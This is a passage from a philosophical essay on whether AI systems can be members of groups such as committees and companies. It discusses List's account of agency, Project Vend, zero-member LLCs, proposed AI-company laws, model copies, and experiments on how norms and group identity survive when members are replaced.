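- It is a tool if nothing it produces counts until a member adopts it. Dee corrects its draft minutes, and they become the minutes when she signs them.
- It occupies a role if the committee has given it authority to decide something, so that its decision is the committee's without anyone adopting it. When it lets a plot to a gardener, the gardener has the plot.
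- It is a full member if it can make commitments with the others and complaints about breaking them run both ways. Dee can demand an explanation if the system spends the fence money on a mower, and Dee owes the system one if she does the same.

Giving an AI system more power in a group doesn't make it a member. A golf club's hired manager may run everything without belonging to the club, while most of the members have no part in running it.

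In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the ruling as a refusal to give an AI system legal standing of its own, and adds that no AI system yet has legal personhood. The ruling doesn't show that the chatbot held a post, since the airline might also have had to pay for a misprinted price list. The chatbot was a tool, because it described fares and had no authority to set them.

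### What a member must be able to do

A committee can hold something to a commitment only if that thing is an agent of some kind. List and Pettit counted a group as an agent if, roughly, it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. List later applied the same conditions to AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. On this view, an agent's hardware may be biological (as in animals), electronic (as in robots) or social (as in courts and companies), and a court is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures.

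List argues that such groups really are agents because we can't explain what they do without treating them as agents, as economists do with firms. If an explanation requires some property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real. Individualists would instead give a longer explanation in terms of the firm's staff. For an AI system, the alternative explanation would be in terms of circuits, and hardly anyone could use it to predict which supplier the system will choose.

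List mainly asks whether AI systems are agents in their own right, but his view also applies to committees. If agency doesn't depend on hardware, electing software in Fay's place changes only part of the committee's hardware. That is no reason to think the committee has stopped being an agent, as long as its decisions are still consistent with one another.

Membership takes more than agency. A dog has goals, but nobody accuses it of breaking a promise. List proposes that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

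- it can judge what is permissible and respond to those judgments;
- it has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it;
- it has control over which option it chooses.

He thinks that well-run companies can meet these conditions and that AI systems could in principle, though he thought the systems of the time fell short. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), he argues that AI systems could have free will for much the same reasons as corporations. He also borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent that we can challenge with reasons and that can give us reasons in return. Today's chatbots can plainly hold such a conversation, but it is harder to establish that the reasons they give govern what they do.

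One objection is that a company can give reasons only because the people in it can, and an AI system has no people in it. List answers that different mechanisms could produce the same ability. This seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't show whether any given system has the ability. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites as opponents, argue that neither robots nor groups are morally responsible.

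Part of List's motive is practical. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that blaming the company itself could have closed this gap, and that AI systems may create similar gaps. He admits that a gap alone doesn't make anything responsible, since a hurricane can also do damage that is nobody's fault. He would let AI systems make high-stakes decisions only if they are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on the liability.

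*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that liability can plausibly be transferred to a group only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. If so, the allotment committee can be responsible for its software as it is for its shed, and the need to hold someone responsible is no reason to make the software a member.

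Some lawyers think accountability requires penalties. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls the capacity to enforce meaningful consequences the most significant attribute of personhood, and notes that nobody can put an AI system in jail. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) answers that a judge could penalize a system with goals by taking away the money and computing power it needs to pursue them, but concedes that nobody yet knows how well this would work. Committees usually use milder penalties. They reproach members, stop trusting them and eventually vote them out, and they could do all of this to an AI system.

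According to List, a being needs consciousness, or the potential for it, to have rights for its own sake, but not to bear responsibility. A university has rights of a different kind, such as the right to own buildings, because they help it do something useful for people. A seat on a committee could come with rights of this kind.

There is also a simple argument that members in general needn't be conscious. The Institute of Philosophy admits whole departments, and a department has no experiences of its own. One can reply that a department consists of people who do, and require that a member either be conscious or contain conscious beings. That would exclude an AI system that isn't conscious. This requirement is coherent, and it will appeal to anyone who thinks a promise needs somebody who would mind breaking it. But ordinary committee rules don't include it, and a committee that trusted its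 secretary for other reasons could do without it.

### Acting together with software

Recent papers on joint action differ on how much an AI system can share with its human partners. *Acting with AI* (2026) uses an early version of Bratman's theory of shared intention, which also requires each party to stay committed for as long as the other does. According to the paper, current AI systems don't form shared intentions or have normative commitments, but create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. This illusion becomes dangerous when a user believes there is a shared plan while the system is working toward a different outcome.

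The danger is real, but the paper supports its general denial with a 2004 article, which long predates these systems. For Bratman, intentions matter largely because of their role in planning, where they settle a question and rule out options that conflict with the answer. A system does much of this if it sticks to a plan for weeks, turns down purchases that would disrupt the plan and warns its partners about delays. But it may lack the standing to complain when the others drop the plan.

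*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) takes a less demanding view and describes plans as a form of joint commitment between a project's participants. It warns that writing down a goal for a system doesn't ensure that everyone interprets the goal compatibly or that the goal stays up to date.

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) formally models what remains of a joint commitment when one agent withdraws. In its example, three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, have jointly committed to go to a party, and *b* stops answering the group chat. In the resulting model, *b* has violated the commitment, while *a* and *c* are still jointly committed to going. Nothing in this example requires the agents to be human. But a logic of commitments shows only what follows once agents have committed themselves, so we can't use it to determine who is able to do so.

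### A shopkeeper called Claudius

Project Vend is a well-documented trial of an AI system in an organisational role. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could keep notes, search the web and talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

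According to The Decoder, in the first phase Claudius lost money, had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave Claudius software to track customers, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic found that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the system and that it still made legal errors. AllMind's *Project Vend* mentions a second AI agent that served as chief executive, so both the shop's boss and its shopkeeper were AI systems.

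Claudius occupied a role, because the prices it chose were the shop's prices, but it wasn't a full member of any group. Its instructions called it an owner, yet Anthropic could have closed the shop at any time without owing it an explanation. Conversability also isn't enough for membership. A member has to be open to reasons but also stand by what it has agreed to, and Claudius was far too easy to persuade, as the tungsten cubes show.

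In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, with an AI agent called Luna in charge. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees. Luna gave these human employees their places, much as Bo and Cy gave Dee hers. So an AI system can give a newcomer a post without being a full member itself.

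### A company with no members

US law may already allow a limited liability company (LLC) that is run by software and has no members. An LLC is a business whose owners aren't normally liable for its debts. The law calls these owners "members", even if they do none of the company's work.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that Bitcoin makes it easier for software to do business on its own account, and suggested an LLC without members as its legal form. The law professor Shawn Bayern's method, which he developed in later work, is short:

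1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rule book, which says that the company will do whatever a certain program determines.
3. The person leaves, and nobody takes their place.

A program can control a company that can own property and make contracts. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that this works because an enforceable agreement can attach legal effects to any state of an algorithm that people can discern. Under such an agreement, the company might accept an offer whenever the program displays "yes". *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) adds that the software needn't be intelligent. A program that tossed a coin would do, so controlling a company is no evidence that software is an agent, let alone a member of a group.

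Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that stays without members for a set time, so much depends on whether the operating agreement can override that rule. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies to critics who expect judges to find some way to block the arrangement, because his reading is too far from legal experience, because they fear robots, or because law exists to promote human rights. In a shorter piece, Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human members guarantee human control, but it is less useful for predicting what judges will do, since they could refuse to recognise either arrangement.

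According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI system probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. That doesn't affect Bayern's method, in which a human starts the company and then leaves.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the method works and finds it alarming. He argues that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime, and that banning them would be hard because a company can move to a more permissive jurisdiction. Bayern agrees that a ban would be hard. Courts generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so one permissive jurisdiction may be enough to defeat a ban.

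If the founder of an LLC left it with no members and a program running it, the company would keep its name, property and debts, but it probably wouldn't be a social group. It would have no individuals to make up a group, unless the program itself counted as several members. A company can therefore continue legally after the group is gone, and finding it in the register a century later wouldn't prove that any group had survived.

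### Laws on AI persons and AI managers

According to AI Frontiers, four US states have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three laws to 2022, 2023 and 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed its bill in April 2026 by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the bill excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person".

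These bans don't determine who may run a company. A company is already a legal person, and it remains one whether a human or a program makes its decisions. Bills in two other states would go further. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would deny AI systems personhood and bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers. A bill in the Missouri House would void any such appointment. Neither was on AI Frontiers' list of enacted laws in September 2026. In the terms used here, these bills would stop AI systems from occupying certain roles, regardless of how well they did the work.

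Delaware is considering the opposite approach in a draft bill that would create the "artificial intelligence company". Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage the company, and its only member would have to be a human being or a Delaware business. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature. Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is the state's partner in the project, argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal form provides a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that a state can dissolve the corporations it creates but can't revoke a human being's fundamental rights.

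The draft binds the AI manager to the operating agreement but lists only the company and its owner as able to enforce it. Because the manager cannot enforce the agreement against them, it occupies a role without being a full member in the philosophical sense. If the company loses its AI manager, the owner must run the company and name a new manager within 30 days, so the company could survive any number of AI managers. But it dissolves if it loses its owner, the one party it calls a member, and has no other owner.

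That party needn't be human, because the draft allows an ordinary Delaware LLC to be the owner, though it forbids one AI company to own another. If Bayern is right, this might be an LLC with no members. The owner would still have to name a living human as its representative, but the representative's role could involve little more than receiving letters.

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill that would allow companies to operate through AI agents, without employees. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026) explains that such companies would need the word "Automated" in their names.

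Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre oppose companies without human control. They want each company to have a known person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct, but they admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. They also fear that an AI-run company in trouble could move its assets to thousands of sister companies, because software, unlike people, can copy itself.

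### One member or many copies

Copying makes it hard to count the members of a group that includes an AI model. When the committee elected Dee, it gained one member. If it elects an AI model, the same model may be running in thousands of other places, including the landlord's office.

If the member is the model, the committee's secretary also works for the landlord and sits on the next village's committee, so it could hardly promise to keep the committee's plans from the landlord. If the member is a single run of the model, the secretary who agreed to the fence on Monday may be gone by Tuesday, and the committee would change members several times a day. A better candidate is a continuing agent with its own name, records, instructions and authority, whatever model it runs on. Claudius remained the shopkeeper as Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, and Luna runs on models from two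 different companies. Such an agent can have a record of its promises and the power to keep them, so others can hold it to its word.

An AI member would then last much as Hobbes thought a city does, through the continuity of its acts rather than its material. But anyone with access can copy the records, so two agents might have equally good claims to the same seat. The committee could make a rule about this, as Hawley's book group could for the twins who took turns.

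Copies of an AI system cause problems even if each has its own place in the group. One concern, raised in AI Frontiers, is that if AI systems could vote in elections, one company could create huge numbers of voters. In an abstract that appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum 2026), Claudio Zucca makes a related point about liability: many AI entities may run on the same model, so a single defect can cause harm across all of them.

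The effect on a committee is easy to calculate. Suppose each of three members is wrong about one question in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is wrong when exactly two of them are, or all three:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a committee's three members each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, and decide by majority vote, the committee errs less than 3% of the time. If the members are copies that always make the same mistakes, it errs 10% of the time, and two of the seats add nothing. Copies with different information or instructions would do better, but probably not as well as three independent members.

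A committee of identical copies would also lack much of what interested Gilbert, List and Pettit about groups. Members who always agree, and are each consistent, never produce the contradictory majorities that forced the court in Pettit's example to form a view of its own. If the copies are really one party, they also have no joint commitment, because their agreement is a personal decision that the party can cancel alone.

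The Delaware draft would let the owner change an AI manager's structure, abilities and training without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them stayed correct. The draft's definition of an AI agent doesn't specify how large a change would make the manager a different one. For an AI member of a committee, it would be sensible to ask whether a new version accepts the old one's promises as its own and answers complaints about them.

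Even if it does, someone decides what the new version will be like. Whoever controls an AI secretary could retrain it until it no longer objects to selling the shed, whereas Dee has no such control over Eli's opinions. If Dee and Eli control the secretary, it can hardly hold them to anything and is more like an employee than a colleague. If a software company controls it, Dee and Eli may in effect have elected the company as secretary.

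## Experiments on norms and identity when members are replaced

When Dee joined the allotment committee, she probably picked up many of its habits by watching Bo and Cy. Psychologists can study this kind of learning by giving a small laboratory group a habit and then replacing its members one at a time. They have also described changes to a boat, a band or a university and asked people whether it is still the same one. Whether a group's habits survive is a separate question from whether the group does, because the settlers took up the old committee's rules without being the old committee, and a committee can drop its oldest habit and still be the same committee.

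### Habits that outlast the people who began them

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment based on a visual illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. The members of each group said aloud how far they thought the light had moved. At first most members were stooges told to exaggerate the distance, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the stooges with newcomers one at a time, and later replaced the early newcomers too. The estimates gradually shrank to normal, but they stayed too high for several replacements after the last stooge had left, as newcomers learned the exaggeration from participants who had themselves been taken in.

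Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief, because newcomers keep shifting it back towards what people would naturally think. They inferred that a belief that lasts, even a superstition, must have some value of its own. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one illusion. The newcomers could see the light for themselves, and what they saw was evidence against the group's estimate. But many of a committee's rules, such as having the chair speak last, can't be tested by looking at the allotments.

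In an experiment published in 1971, Weick and Gilfillan planted strategies for solving a task instead of a false belief. One effective strategy passed faithfully through several generations of members, while groups soon abandoned a more complicated one. It is hard to tell whether the easier strategy lasted because newcomers learned it from the others or because they saw for themselves that it was the obvious thing to do. In *Studying cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) mention a similar problem with simple behaviours that individuals could easily learn by trial and error.

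In a later experiment, groups of four had to agree whether to solve anagrams on red or blue cards, and the experimenters decided which colour would earn more that day. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member. This continued for 10 to 15 generations, so the whole membership changed at least twice. The groups tended to settle on the colour that paid better, and members taught newcomers to choose it through accurate advice, invented reasons and pressure.

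Newcomers also seem to copy more when they can't easily check whether their own ideas work. In another experiment, chains of people built towers. The towers improved steadily from one generation to the next when the experimenters measured each one immediately. When they waited five minutes and tested the tower's stability before measuring it, the towers hardly improved, but the designs within each chain became more distinctive. Committees often can't tell for years whether a new way of letting plots is any better, which may be why their odder customs last.

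These experiments show that a norm can survive the replacement of everyone who began it, at least for a while, if newcomers overlap with people who already follow it. They don't show that the last four people in the anagram experiment were the same group as the first four. The experimenters called them one group because they had set up the succession that way. And nobody would say that a group in the light experiment ended when its estimates returned to normal.

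### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can form conventions of their own. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of 24 agents that ran on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In each round the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same list of ten letters. Both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five rounds but weren't told that they belonged to a larger population.

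Each population came to use a single letter, no matter which of four models from 2023 and 2024 its agents ran on. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter.

Critics objected that such behaviour looks just like data leakage, in which models repeat a known result because they read about similar games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the research but accepts that more work is needed. The objection is less convincing because the populations in the original experiment favoured some letters over others, and different models had different favourites. The standard theory of these games gives every letter an equal chance of winning, so an agent that was only repeating the theory would have no reason to favour any letter.

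Once the agents agreed on a convention, they kept it indefinitely. But the group's membership hadn't changed, so this shows only that a convention can be stable without turnover. To see what could overturn a convention, the experimenters added agents that always used a rival name. If there were enough of them, the whole population switched. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people in which a determined minority of about 25% was enough. In their own experiments, the number needed varied because some conventions were harder to dislodge than others. This suggests that in a group of people and AI systems, the AI systems could change the group's habits while still a minority, provided they all insisted on the same alternative.

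The results also suggest that replacing the agents one at a time would probably leave the convention in place. In a test with only two names, an agent that failed to match its partner in its first round switched names 97.3% of the time, and one that succeeded kept its name 99.4% of the time. A newcomer to a population that already agreed on a name would pick the other one about half the time, fail to match its partner, and almost always switch.

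Suppose instead that new agents with empty memories replaced all the old ones at once. They would have to start again, but they might well settle on the same name without learning it from the old agents, because populations running on the same model tend to favour the same names.

This makes it harder to interpret a norm that survives when AI systems replace people. If three AI systems run the allotment committee just as Dee, Eli and Fay did, the systems may have learned to do so from them, or they may run every committee that way. An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing people who share an unusual custom with AI agents, one at a time, and comparing the agents' behavior with that of agents that had never met the group.

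### A rowboat with new planks

*The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, is the largest study of whether people think something is still the same thing. The researchers told people about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago. Over the years he has replaced every plank, and last month he used the old planks to build a second boat to the original plan. Two friends want to borrow Drifter but disagree about which boat it is.

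The researchers put the question to 2,722 people in 22 countries. Of the 2,426 who passed a comprehension check, 64% chose the repaired boat, with the new planks. The figure was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. In Colombia, where the participants belonged to the indigenous Nasa people, 71% chose the boat made of the old planks. Whichever boat they chose, people were about 79% certain on average. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more evenly split. Among those with the lowest score, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those with the highest.

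Rose and colleagues took this to show that the case is a real puzzle that pulls people towards two incompatible answers. Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues dispute that in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*. According to Dranseika's *Two Ships of Theseus*, they object that the data show that different people disagree, not that any one person feels torn. Their objection seems right, particularly as most people were so confident. Participants also couldn't answer that both boats were Drifter, or that neither was.

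Most people in most of the countries think that an object can survive the replacement of all its parts, even when a rival has been built from the old parts. But a large minority disagree, so an argument about turnover in groups shouldn't rely on everyone finding this obvious. Judgements about objects also don't carry over directly to groups. Hobbes, for example, agreed with the minority about the ship but still thought that a city could survive the replacement of all its people.

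### What people think a group is for

Other experiments have asked about groups directly. In one experiment from *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues recruited 234 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read about a nation, a band, a university, a conference or a scientific paper that had changed for better or worse. For example, a band that mostly wrote moving songs began to write mostly shallow ones, or the reverse. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the thing described was no longer the same. The average rating was 5.67 when it had got worse and 4.99 when it had got better.

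What counts as better depends on who is judging. In a further experiment, 244 people considered a scout club that either added lessons about being a good Christian to almost every trip or dropped them from almost every trip, and a science conference that came to focus on either military technology or climate change. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that a group was no longer the same after a liberal change, and the reverse was true after a conservative change. The correlations were modest, at about 0.25 in each direction. But if the pattern holds for larger changes, such as replacing a court's judges with AI, people who welcome AI judges and people who dread them may disagree about whether it is still the same court, even if they agree on every other fact about it.

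De Freitas and colleagues think this happens because people assume that a thing is good deep down, so that losing its good features takes it away from its true nature. They tested the idea on 640 people with a story about the Iserlohn Institute, an imaginary school in Nazi Germany that taught both ordinary subjects and Nazi ideology until a new rector abolished one kind of course. When the story described the school as academic at heart, people were more likely to say it was no longer the same after it turned entirely to Nazi ideology. When the school was Nazi at heart, they were more likely to say this after it gave up the ideology, so their answers weren't just a way of expressing disapproval.

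A group's purpose may matter more than whether it gets better or worse. In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia added versions of the story in which the institute stops teaching and becomes either a Jewish aid organisation or a weapons laboratory. They also told people about a band in which some of the original members leave and others join. In some versions the band keeps writing songs of one kind or another, and in others it only plays covers, to raise money for charity or for drugs. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (the old group no longer exists) to 7 (it still exists).

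| Group | Participants | Purpose kept | Purpose lost | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 293 | 4.24 | 2.75 | 3.83 | 3.15 |
| Band | 247 | 4.00 | 2.29 | 3.43 | 2.87 |

Losing the purpose lowered the ratings by about one and a half points, more than twice as much as a change for the worse did. In follow-up experiments with 203 and 191 people, the researchers used a statistical method that searches for the pattern of causes that best fits the data. Of the judgements compared, it identified only those about purpose as a direct cause of judgements about survival. One weakness is that participants were asked whether the change fitted the group's "true purpose", and some may have taken this as another way of asking whether it was still the same group. The difference in ratings between the stories is more convincing because it doesn't depend on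 that question. It also fits the earlier suggestion that the allotment committee could rewrite its procedures but might not survive a decision to run a cinema.

The band case comes closest to testing turnover, but it isn't a very good test. Only some of the members leave, and they leave in every version, so the ratings don't show how much their departure mattered. Even when the band kept its purpose, the average rating was exactly in the middle of the scale. A better test would vary the number of members who leave and keep everything else the same.

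Diamantis (2022), in *Corporate Identity*, reports that a neutral change, such as a turnover in administration, didn't make people think the Nazi-era school had become a different one. But De Freitas and colleagues didn't test a turnover on its own, because in every version of their story the new rector arrived with a new curriculum.

Diamantis is more helpful on how the law differs from ordinary judgement. In US law a company remains liable for its crimes after its owners, managers or internal rules change, and only something like dissolution ends its liability. Diamantis takes this as a sign of what a company is under the law, because criminal law forbids punishing one person for another's crime. This is better evidence than the landlord's bill, since an heir can inherit a debt but not a prison sentence. It still isn't conclusive, because when two companies merge, the new one inherits the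 criminal liability of both, though it can't be identical to each of them. Compared with the law, ordinary people may be more willing to treat a company with new leaders and a new way of doing business as a different one, but Diamantis presents this as a prediction that still needs testing.

He also cites research finding that members tend to think their group has continued if it has passed its core values and traditions down the generations and if its history makes a connected story. The survival of a norm may therefore be one of the main reasons members believe their group has survived, though it isn't the same thing as the group surviving.

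### Groups with the same members

Experiments have also tested cases like the committee and the quiz team, which had the same members in January. Noyes, Keil and colleagues (2023), in *Same people, different group*, found that people count two groups when the same individuals have different roles and relations. People did this even when the groups had the same function, as when the same people play chess together on Monday and on Tuesday. Participants also rated groups as existing in space and time, as concrete objects do. They could judge the same person exemplary as a member of one group and blameworthy as a member of another, even though both groups had the same members.

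These results suggest that ordinary thinking is closer to the view of groups as structured wholes than to the view that a group is just its members. One of the researchers, Katherine Ritchie, defends the structural view. Horden and López de Sa could still reply that people are confusing misleading remarks with false ones, and the experiments can't easily rule this out. The experiments also don't show what people would say if the roles stayed the same and everyone in them changed.

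Children's ideas of membership change as they grow up. *Groups as institutions* describes four experiments with 229 children aged four to nine. Even the youngest could understand that an agreed rule can make someone a member. But when the rule and friendship conflicted, children of four and five judged membership by friendship, while those of six to nine judged it by the rule. An AI secretary that Dee and Eli had properly elected would meet the older children's standard more easily than the younger ones'.

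The experiments didn't ask about AI members, and Diamantis knows of little research on what people count as part of a company. He thinks people might include a company's digital systems, because they tend to identify a thing with whatever makes it act as it does, and companies increasingly act through software. He suggests asking people when a company is responsible for harm that its algorithms cause. Their answers would be useful but wouldn't show whether people count the software as a member.

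### What people mean by "the same"

People who say that a band isn't the same any more may not mean that it has ceased to exist. *One—But Not the Same* raises this problem for experiments on personal identity. We can say that a man is no longer the same person and still call him "he", which treats him as numerically one man. Similarly, readers of the story about the band are told that "the band now" plays covers, and are then asked whether the old band still exists. Someone who answers no may only mean that it has lost what made it worth hearing.

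The wording in the study by Rose, Schaffer and Tobia makes this less likely, because one character claims that something new and different has replaced the old group. But people also talk that way about friends who have found religion. It might help to ask about something that depends on numerical identity, such as whether the band still has to play a concert it agreed to before the changes. Even then, some people might think a new band had taken over the old one's promises.

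How much these answers matter depends on what determines whether a group persists. If the rules for using words like "committee" determine it, as Thomasson's approach suggests, then the judgements of people who know how to use the word are good evidence, though quick answers to an online survey may not fully reflect that knowledge. If humanity is a species in Hull's sense, survey answers are much weaker evidence, because descent doesn't depend on what people think.

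Two of the three researchers who ran the study of purposes think ordinary judgements should have no authority in this area, because people see purposes everywhere, which the two regard as superstition. In an earlier experiment by Rose, people's judgements about whether a rock had survived depended on whether it still supplied minerals to tiny organisms. Whether the rock had a small dent or had become powder made no detectable difference.

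That is a good reason to distrust what people say about rocks, but a weaker reason to distrust what they say about clubs and courts. The villagers set up the committee to run the allotments, so it isn't superstitious to consider that purpose when deciding whether the committee still exists. The rock was not made for a purpose, and neither was humanity, unless a god gave it one. People who say that humanity would survive as long as somebody carried on its work may be relying on a purpose that it never had.

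## Speed of replacement, splits and gaps

The allotment committee is an easy case because its members left one at a time, none of them came back to reclaim a seat, and the committee never stopped meeting for long. Accounts that agree about its survival differ when a group replaces its members faster, splits, or is inactive for years.

### Newcomers in the minority

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Persistence of Social Groups* (1898), asked why people call a state or an army the same one after all its original members have gone. Members alive at the same time can form a unit by influencing each other, but later members can't influence earlier ones, so something else has to connect them. A shared territory helps but isn't enough. If conquerors drive out a whole population, we don't say the old state carries on with new inhabitants.

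Simmel put more weight on the fact that members rarely change all at once. At any moment, those who were already there greatly outnumber those who are arriving. Humans have no mating season, so there is never a day on which one generation stops and the next begins. With a letter for each member, a group of five might change like this:

abcde → mbcde → mncde → mnode → mnope → mnopq

Each stage shares four of its five members with the next, although the first and last stages share none. Simmel thought that if all five had been replaced at once, one could hardly say the group had kept its identity.

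Suppose a group has 100 members and replaces a tenth of them each year. If it chooses who leaves at random, the share of original members left after *n* years is, on average, 0.9ⁿ. If the longest-serving members always leave first, the originals are gone much sooner.

| Years since the start | Originals left if a random tenth goes each year | Originals left if the longest-serving tenth goes each year | Members shared with the year before |
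|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | none | 90% |
| 22 | 10% | none | 90% |
| 44 | 1% | none | 90% |

If members leave at random, the last original member typically leaves after about half a century. Replacing everyone in one evening has the same final result, but the new membership shares nobody with the one immediately before it.

Simmel's argument relies on the last column, which is the same for both ways of choosing who leaves. In his view, it doesn't matter how soon the original members are gone, as long as no single step is too large. But newcomers need not always be in the minority. Nobody would think that a football team ceased to exist by replacing six of its eleven players in one summer. Whether newcomers are the majority also depends on which moments one compares. Most of the team's players in August are new since May, but if they arrived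 one by one, there was never a day when most of the players were new since the day before.

Simmel distrusted appeals to gradual change, which he thought usually explain nothing. Even when a group's members are replaced gradually, he wrote, the gradualness explains only how we come to regard the group as persisting, not the change of members. He also believed that, strictly speaking, only individuals exist, and that we treat a group as one thing because its members' relations are too complicated to trace. Gradual change may therefore only stop people from noticing that a group has ceased to exist, rather than keep it in existence.

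### What the overlap is for

Simmel's example of the Catholic clergy suggests that gradual change does more than this. Priests don't inherit their posts, but enough of them always remain in office to initiate the newcomers, and they leave only after spending long enough with their successors to pass on the spirit of the group. The overlap gives them time to teach, much as it did in the laboratory groups that passed on their habits. To find out whether overlap also matters in itself, we need cases where either overlap or teaching occurs without the other.

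If a council of 100 replaced a random tenth of its members every night, each night's council would share nine-tenths of its members with the previous night's, as Simmel requires. But after 44 nights, only about one of the original members would be left. The average member would serve for about ten days, so newcomers would soon have only recent arrivals to teach them the council's business.

On a second council, 100 successors sit beside the members for a year without voting. They read the files, ask questions and watch how things are done. Then they take over all the seats on the same morning. No old member serves with a new one, but the new members know everything the old ones could teach them.

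The second council seems to have the better claim to be the original council. If so, overlap matters mainly because it gives people time to learn. Simmel's example of conquest is not evidence against this, because the conquerors neither serve alongside the people they drive out nor learn from them.

Teaching alone doesn't make one group the continuation of another, however. If the allotment committee taught the next village's committee everything it knew, there would still be two committees. The successors on the second council also take over its seats, and this may largely explain why that council survives. Simmel gives an example from the Wars of the Roses. A battle that killed half the English nobility also took away half the strength of the House of Lords, because that strength belonged to particular men. The House of Commons could fill its empty seats with other people. He concluded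 that a group is more secure when its members are easier to replace. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with his emphasis on slow change, because a group with replaceable members can survive losing many of them at once.

The accounts of groups disagree about these councils. If a group is a series of stages linked by shared members, the first council survives and the second doesn't. If it is a structure or a body of norms, both can survive, however quickly people pass through the posts. On Gilbert's account, newcomers need someone to commit themselves with, and the second council's successors could have made that commitment during their year of training. If a council is a group agent, the first is less likely to survive than the second, because soon nobody will have been there long enough to remember what it decided.

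### How many members can go at once

A group of 100 can survive the replacement of one member. It is hard to believe that it could survive replacing 50 at once but not 51, and the same is true of any two neighbouring numbers. But if replacing one more member never makes a difference, the group could also survive replacing all 100 at once, and overlap between old and new members wouldn't matter in itself.

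In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses an argument of this form about a surgeon who could replace any number of a person's memories and character traits. He compares it with the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, which seems to imply that a single grain is a heap, though we know it isn't. We also accept that there are borderline heaps, and we don't think this is because we know too little about sand. A defender of overlap can likewise say that replacing five members overnight preserves the group, that replacing all 100 ends it, and that for some numbers in between there is no right answer.

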